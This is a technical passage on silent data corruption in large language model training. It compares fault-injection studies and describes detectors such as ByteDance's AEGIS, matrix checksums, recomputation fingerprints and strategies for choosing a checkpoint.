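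Language models generally use forms of normalisation that keep no running variance, so they can't fail in this way, but they do use Adam. In He's runs that degraded through the optimiser, the running averages were between 2.7 × 10⁸ and 1.2 × 10¹⁹. If a program clips the gradient to a length of 1, no entry can exceed 1, so an average that large can come only from a fault after clipping.

He argued that the same conditions apply to any single hardware failure in a network of any size. The later experiments suggest that this is too strong, because faults did lasting damage even with clipping at 1. An error may only need to be large relative to normal gradients. If a gradient of length 1 is spread equally over 60 million weights, each entry is about 0.00013, so an entry close to 1 is thousands of times larger than normal.

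Finding slow damage also requires long runs. In *Exploring and Mitigating Failure Behavior of Large Language Model Training Workloads*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025) injected transient faults into forward results, gradients and optimiser states. According to Tyagi and colleagues, the experiments included more than 300,000 runs and took more than 5,000 hours of computing. That is roughly a minute per run, which is long enough to detect a crash but probably not a gradual drift. Tyagi and colleagues' own runs averaged about an hour and a half.

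### Where the experiments disagree

Experiments differ on how well the forward pass tolerates faults. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* found it robust, *TrainSDC* found lasting damage from query and key faults, and Tyagi and colleagues found forward-pass errors among the most dangerous. These findings conflict partly because the teams counted different things as damage.

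| Source | Model size | Length of run | Smallest rise in loss counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TrainSDC*, comparison of locations | 124 and 135 million weights | about 800 to 950 steps | about 0.0005 |
| *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, comparison of kernels | 60 million | 1,000 steps | about 0.006 |
| Tyagi and colleagues | 124 and 355 million | more than 7,713 steps | about 0.01 |

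The two results on attention may both be right, because a final deviation of 0.003 would be six times the normal variation in *TrainSDC* but too small to distinguish from the differences between seeds in the kernel experiments.

The faults also differed in extent. The kernel experiments corrupted individual products but left the stored queries and keys intact, so the backward pass could still use them. *TrainSDC* corrupted 100,000 stored numbers at once, and Tyagi and colleagues repeatedly corrupted whole patches of a layer's output. Even if a forward pass tolerates a few wrong products, it may not tolerate corruption on this scale.

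The language-model experiments gave largely consistent results for faults in the backward pass. These faults can do lasting damage almost anywhere they occur, unless they affect only the weight gradients of one layer on one of many machines.

### Models thousands of times larger

There is little evidence on how model size affects the damage. The largest model in these injection experiments has 1.3 billion weights, while Meta has reported a hardware fault in a model with two trillion. In the 10,000-step runs, the largest model lost the least, but its runs used a different mix of flipped bits. With FP16, 11.0% of runs of the smaller GPT-2 finished with changed perplexity, compared with 13.8% for the larger version. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025) describes a defective node that computed correctly until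 it trained a model with a larger hidden size, and then produced NaNs. Injection can't reproduce this effect, because the researcher decides when the fault occurs.

The number of machines affects which errors matter. Suppose all machines should get the same value for a gradient entry, but an error multiplies one machine's value by 256. The average across 16 machines would be 17 times the correct value, but across 10,000 machines it would be only 2.6% too large. If the error multiplied the value by 65,536, even the average across 10,000 machines would be 7.6 times the correct value. Large runs should therefore tolerate many of the moderate errors that did damage in the experiments, but not the extreme ones.

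The injected faults were also far more frequent than those reported in production. At the rates reported by Meta and ByteDance, a run on 100,000 GPUs would have at most about 11 detected events a week. If each event set training back 40 steps and a step took ten seconds, the run would lose less than 1% of the week's progress.

That estimate treats each event as one short fault. Meta's 37 interruptions came from only seven servers, and an undetected defective machine can make errors for weeks. In the experiments, faults that recurred in at least one step in 20 were much more dangerous than isolated ones, so the risk to a large run depends mainly on how long a defective machine stays in it.

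## How a wrong loss or gradient is detected and repaired

A defective machine stays in a run until someone notices it, which is difficult because nobody observes the nominal loss f, the loss defined by exact arithmetic. Every loss in a training log is a value of F that some machine computed, and every logged gradient length is the length of g, so developers can't check F against f.

A developer can look for errors in two ways, though each misses some. One is to assume what normal values look like and watch for departures from them. The other is to repeat part of the computation and compare the results. If the developer trusts the repeated run, it serves as a reference computation.

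| Method | What it compares a result with | Errors it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| watching the loss, gradient and updates | earlier steps | errors that leave their size normal |
| known-answer test | a stored correct result | defects that the test doesn't trigger |
| comparing copies of the weights | copies on other machines | errors in the shared gradient |
| repeating work on another machine | the other machine's result | errors that both machines make |
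| repeating work on the same chip | the chip's own first result | defects that give the same wrong answer twice |
| checksum | the same total, calculated another way | errors smaller than the rounding error |

### Watching for abnormal values

The checks that need the least compute look for NaNs and sudden jumps in the loss. *TrainSDC* tested both on a model built like Llama 3.2-1B. With ten corrupted numbers in nearly every step, the final loss deviated from the healthy loss by 0.017, and neither check reduced this deviation. With 100,000 corrupted numbers, both checks kept training from diverging, but the final deviation was still about 0.12.

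*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* proposes watching the updates, since an error in g does harm only through the change it makes to the weights. For each group of weights, the detector calculates the root mean square of the updates, a kind of average size. It records the largest of these averages, R, and measures how much R has changed since the previous step, ΔR. It also measures ΔG, the rise in the gradient's length before clipping. It raises an alarm if

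ΔR > μ / (α√ΔG)

Here μ is the average ΔR during warm-up, and α, which the team set to 0.05, controls the sensitivity. If μ is 0.001 and the gradient's length rises by 1, R has to change by more than 0.02 to raise an alarm. If the length rises by 100, a change of 0.002 is enough. An infinite or NaN length always raises an alarm.

After an alarm, the program computes the step again. In the 10,000-step injection runs, this restored the final loss to its healthy value, to two decimal places, for all three model sizes. The detector slowed training by about 1% and raised no false alarms in healthy runs. But the team switched the fault off during each recomputation, so the second attempt was always correct, whereas a defective chip might repeat the error.

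The formula also implies that the detector will miss some faults. If the gradient doesn't get longer, ΔG is zero and the threshold is infinite, so a fault that sets the gradient to zero or reverses its sign raises no alarm on the step where it occurs. A small constant bias barely changes R from one step to the next, and a fault already present during warm-up contributes to the baseline for normal values.

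*TrainSDC* tested the same detector with ten corrupted numbers per step, and the detector removed only about 40% of the final deviation. It did better with 100,000 corrupted numbers per step, keeping the deviation at around 0.005 while unprotected training diverged. The detector also slowed training by 11% to 12% in these tests, perhaps because each update used few examples, which would make a fixed delay per update more noticeable.

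### Known-answer tests

A developer can test a machine without assuming what values are normal by giving it a job whose correct result is already known. The cloud provider that lent Ma and colleagues their defective nodes trains a small language model on each node and compares the output with stored values. It runs this test when it installs a node and again when a customer returns it. A node that starts to fail during a months-long run therefore isn't tested until the run ends.

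The test must also use numbers that trigger the defect. Lei and colleagues scaled the inputs of a matrix multiplication that sometimes went wrong on one GPU, and errors occurred only when the inputs were in certain ranges. This is a clear case of a weight-dependent fault in a chip used for training. A chip with such a fault can pass a test with one set of numbers and fail in training with another.

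Tests also need to run long enough for errors to appear. In the experience of Elsen and colleagues, a bad machine usually shows its first error within 1,000 seconds of running a real training job and almost never after 10,000. At ByteDance, the interval between errors on the same GPU ranged from seconds to days.

### Repeating the work during training

Comparing two runs of the same work is simplest when healthy chips produce identical bits. If two chips add the same numbers in different orders, rounding can give 1 on one chip and 1.0078 on the other. A comparison that tolerates this difference would also miss a fault that flips the last fraction bit of 1. Deterministic software fixes the order, so any difference is evidence of an error. Elsen and colleagues note that the resulting slowdown can be anything from negligible to large.

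In ordinary data-parallel training, every machine should hold the same weights and optimiser state. Each can reduce its copy to a short number, called a checksum, and compare it with the others', which adds almost no overhead. This detects an error in one machine's update but not in one machine's gradient, because the machines sum their gradients, which spreads the error to every copy. It also doesn't work if the machines divide the weights between them to save memory, because there are then no copies to compare.

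Elsen and colleagues introduced these checksums and once found that a third of the machines agreed on one value and two thirds on another. So many machines could hardly have made the same error independently. They attribute the split to the machines passing the finished sums round a ring, where a number corrupted on the way reaches every machine further along. Lei and colleagues found no such communication errors at ByteDance and suggest that checks on the network links prevent them.

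Checking the gradients themselves requires extra computation. Ma and colleagues propose adding a shadow worker, which repeats one machine's batch at each step and compares the two gradients. They liken it to the scanners that Google ran on standby hardware while training Gemini. With 1,000 machines, one shadow adds 0.1% to the hardware, but it checks each machine only once every 1,000 steps. Its first check would catch a machine like Node 14, whose gradient was wrong at every step in one experiment. If a machine made errors in only 1% of its steps, the shadow would need 100,000 steps on average to find it.

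Running every operation twice avoids this delay but normally doubles the work. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces this overhead by using work that many training programs already repeat. Where a program recomputes forward values to save memory, the system compares the two results. It runs the remaining duplicates when the GPU would otherwise be idle. On up to 32 GPUs, training was 3% to 14% slower than without protection. The overhead would be reduced less for a program that doesn't already recompute its values.

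The recomputation runs on the same chip as the original computation, so it detects only errors that differ between the two runs. It would miss a defect as consistent as the one in Facebook's core 59. It would also miss the rounding errors and software bugs that all healthy chips share.

### A checksum for matrix multiplication

A program can also check a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Take

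A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = AB = [19 22; 43 50]

where semicolons separate the rows. The rows of C add up to 41 and 93. There is a second way to get these totals: add up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiply A by the result. The first total is 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and the second is 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

Suppose the chip returns 54 instead of 50. The second row of C then adds up to 97, while the other calculation still gives 93, so the row contains an error of 4. The same check on the columns gives 76 instead of 72 for the second column. The wrong entry is therefore in the second row and second column, and subtracting 4 corrects it.

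For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the row check needs only one multiplication for every 4,096 used to compute the product. It misses errors that cancel out within the same row, and any error in A or B that occurred before the multiplication.

Rounding makes the check harder to use. Suppose a row of C has 4,096 entries, all between 1 and 2. Rounding to bfloat16 changes each entry by up to 0.004. If these errors are independent, their sum is typically about 0.14, so the check can't distinguish a fault that changes one entry by 0.1 from normal rounding.

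Ma and colleagues tried such checksums on their defective nodes, using a standard formula for the largest difference that rounding could cause. The formula assumes that the number of products in each sum, multiplied by the format's relative precision, is below 0.01. For 4,096 products, the result is 0.0005 in FP32 but 32 in bfloat16. In bfloat16, the check raised false alarms on healthy nodes. In FP32, it raised no false alarms on them, but it flagged errors frequently on Node 14 and rarely or never on the other defective nodes.

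Ma and colleagues offer three explanations for the missed errors. The errors may have been smaller than the allowed rounding error, they may have occurred outside the matrix multiplications, or the extra work may have prevented them by reducing the load on the chip. The switch to FP32 might also have contributed, if it used different circuits. A faulty GPU at ByteDance made errors only when its matrix unit executed a particular kind of instruction. Other circuits in the same part of the chip gave correct answers for the same inputs.

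### AEGIS, ByteDance's two-stage detector

Lei and colleagues' detector, AEGIS, makes checksums usable in low precision by taking the row totals from the matrix unit's FP32 sums before the chip rounds them to bfloat16. The team injected errors as large as the median difference that rounding still caused. The new checksums detected 98% of these errors, while checksums of the rounded results detected none. Checksums of the rounded results detected every error only when the errors were 10,000 times as large.

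A second check covers attention. Each token's attention shares add up to 1, so in the backward pass, the gradients of the values must have the same total as the signals that arrive from the attention output. If two tokens have shares of (0.73, 0.27) and (0.5, 0.5) and the signals are 2 and −1, the gradients are 0.96 and 0.04. The signals and the gradients both add up to 1. If a fault changes the 0.73 to 0.83, the gradients add up to 1.2 instead. The check can't detect a query that was already wrong before attention began, because the shares computed from it still add up to 1.

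The third check uses recomputation, as *SpareTrain* does. AEGIS reduces an output to a short fingerprint that records whether each bit position has an odd or even number of ones across all the output's values, then compares the fingerprints of the original and recomputed outputs. Only the last output in a chain of operations needs a fingerprint, because any earlier error changes that output.

AEGIS handles a suspicious checksum in several steps:

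1. It compares the difference between the two totals with a threshold based on recent differences. An alarm temporarily doubles the threshold, which limits the number of further alarms.
2. It saves only the data needed to repeat the suspicious part, such as the row with the largest difference.
3. It waits until the GPU is idle, repeats the calculation and compares the results bit by bit.
4. If they differ, it reports an error, and the team can remove the GPU and return to a checkpoint.

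The threshold can be sensitive because a false alarm causes only a little idle time. Training slowed by at most 2.6% with all checks running. In production, ByteDance ran the checksums on only a sample of operations, which reduced the slowdown to 0.86%.

AEGIS confirmed 18 incidents on 13 GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours. Fingerprints detected 12, and checksums and related warnings detected the other six. Thirteen occurred in the first half of the period and five in the second, a drop that Lei and colleagues attribute to the removal of faulty GPUs. One incident, in a run on around 10,000 GPUs, caused pronounced spikes in the loss and the gradient's length, so averaging over even that many GPUs doesn't always hide a fault.

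In another case, a single bit of a saved value flipped between the forward and backward passes without triggering the error-correcting memory. This storage fault, described earlier, leaves F correct, so a check on the loss would not have detected it.

Lei and colleagues also compared AEGIS with the manufacturer's diagnostic tests on eight machines known to be faulty. AEGIS detected errors on all eight when given ten training runs on each, while the diagnostic tests identified two of the machines as faulty. The comparison favours AEGIS because all eight machines had passed offline tests before entering the cluster. Elsewhere, such tests have found about 70% of faulty machines.

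AEGIS also issues a warning when one machine's checksum difference is far larger than those of other machines doing the same operation. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults and six from one GPU whose fault nobody could reproduce. At least three were probably false, since they came from different GPUs during warm-up, when unusual values are common. One confirmed mismatch came from a software bug that wrote data to the wrong place in memory.

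Lei and colleagues report that every incident they saw was non-deterministic, meaning that the same program on the same GPU sometimes gave the right answer. Their method may partly explain this. If a GPU repeats its own calculation, a defect that always gives the same wrong answer produces no mismatch, and AEGIS would dismiss the alarm. In AEGIS, only the warnings that compare machines are likely to reveal such a defect.

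### Protecting the parts where errors hide

In *TrainSDC*'s injection experiments, faults in queries and keys did lasting damage without producing unusual values. The paper therefore proposes computing all queries and keys twice and comparing fingerprints of the results. Other forward faults usually produce values of abnormal size, so the method monitors for these instead of repeating the computation. At a few layers, it measures how much the typical size of the numbers changes when a block adds its output to its input, and compares each machine's change with the median of the others. After an alarm, the program discards the gradients and repeats the step before updating the weights.

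In the backward pass, the method uses loss scaling to try to make errors harmless instead of detecting them. A scaling factor of 2¹⁵ raises a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻⁵. Flipping exponent bit 4 then shrinks the gradient, so the optimiser receives 2⁻³⁶ after the scaling is divided out, and the update loses one small entry. Without scaling, the same flip would increase the gradient to 0.0625.

The best factor depends on the size of the gradients, so it can change during training. On checkpoints of another model, Pythia-1B, 2¹⁵ remained suitable from step 4,000 to step 78,000, after which 2¹³ was better.

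With ten corrupted numbers per step, the full method reduced the final deviation to nearly zero on both test models. With 100,000, it was about 0.0006. Training slowed by 1.65% on the Llama-type model and 6.76% on the Qwen-type model.

The method achieved this despite missing many errors. It detected all faults in queries and keys, but only 41% to 43% of all forward faults when ten numbers were wrong and 78% to 86% when 100,000 were. Of the misses, 29% were in the attention scores and shares, which the program computes from the queries and keys after the protected part ends. Most of the missed faults were apparently harmless in these runs. The method raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps.

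All of these tests used transient faults and repeated the flagged steps without a fault. A permanent defect could corrupt both computations of a query in the same way, so the fingerprints would match.

### What measuring the slope of F can reveal

Programmers often test new derivative code by comparing the gradient from backpropagation with a slope measured by finite differences. On a defective chip, the measured slope is that of F, including the term that backpropagation omits, so comparing it with g could reveal a weight-dependent fault.

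The one-weight network shows what the comparison can and can't establish. At w = 1, the correct gradient is −8.

| Fault | Measured slope of F | g | Do they agree? | Is g correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −8 | −8 | yes | yes |
| loss register always reads 0 | 0 | −8 | no | yes |
| prediction 1 too high | −6 | −6 | yes | no |
| forward product 10% too high | −8.36 | −7.6 | no | no |
| backward signal has wrong sign | −8 | +8 | no | no |

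If the check finds a disagreement, g is not the slope of F, but the error could be in either one. The check can also pass when F differs from f, as when the prediction is always 1 too high, and training then stops at the wrong weight.

Rounding limits the precision of the check. Around a loss of 8, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.03 to 0.06 apart. If the probes are 0.01 to either side of w, rounding the two losses can change the measured slope by more than 2, even on a chip with no fault. With probes 0.5 to either side, the error is at most about 0.05, but in a real network the slope could change considerably over that distance. Intermittent faults also complicate the check, because they may occur during only one of the two evaluations.

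A large network has too many weights to test one by one. A developer can instead move all the weights a short distance in a random direction and compare the change in the loss with the change that g predicts. Each direction requires two forward passes.

To compare g with the slope of f by finite differences, the developer would have to evaluate the loss on a sound machine. But that machine can compute the whole gradient in a single backward pass, and if the program is deterministic, the developer can compare the two gradients bit for bit. Finite differences are therefore more useful for finding errors that all chips share, such as a wrong derivative rule. They can't find compiler bugs that make g the correct gradient of the wrong program.

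### Repeating a step or removing the machine

If a check finds an error before the optimiser updates the weights, the program can discard the gradient and repeat the step, which repairs a transient error completely. If the fault recurs, the repeated step may fail too, or the program may spend much of its time repeating steps. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* acknowledges that a machine with frequent faults needs replacing.

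Restarting the machine isn't a reliable alternative. At ByteDance, a GPU with a known memory fault passed every offline test after a reboot, but the errors returned a month later.

Removing the faulty machine prevents further errors but leaves earlier ones in the weights and in Adam's running averages, including any infinite value of q. A team could reset the affected averages, as researchers have proposed for ordinary gradient spikes. Nobody has established whether resetting them works after silent corruption, which may affect many weights at once.

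### Choosing a checkpoint when nobody knows when the fault began

The usual repair is to return to a checkpoint from before the fault, but it may not be clear from the training log when the fault began. Ma and colleagues point out that a machine may have corrupted training for an unknown time before the first visible spike. Elsen and colleagues recommend going back far enough to feel certain that the checkpoint is clean. They expect hardware that makes undetectable errors to eventually make detectable ones too.

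How far back a team must go to find a clean checkpoint depends on how likely its checks are to catch a defect. If they have a 5% chance of catching a particular defect each hour, the defect has a 29% chance of going unnoticed for a day and a 1% chance of going unnoticed for 90 hours. The team would therefore have to go back 90 hours to be 99% sure of a clean checkpoint. If the checks had a 50% chance of catching the defect each hour, seven hours would be enough.

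If a run is deterministic, the team can test a checkpoint by restarting from the previous one, repeating the training on sound machines with the same data, and checking whether the result matches bit for bit. A match shows that no error affected that interval, but an intermittent fault may have corrupted an earlier one. To be certain, the team would have to repeat every interval since the last checkpoint it trusts, which takes as much computation as retraining from that checkpoint.

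Going back to an earlier checkpoint can also lose more training than the faults did. Faults in the injection experiments lost 30 to 40 steps on average, so ten errors in a week would lose about 400 steps. Returning to a checkpoint from a week earlier would lose about 60,000 steps if each takes ten seconds. When the loss on sound hardware looks normal, it may be better to remove the faulty machine and continue. But that average comes from small models and short faults, and it does little to rule out a case like node 6, where one late spike ruined the model.
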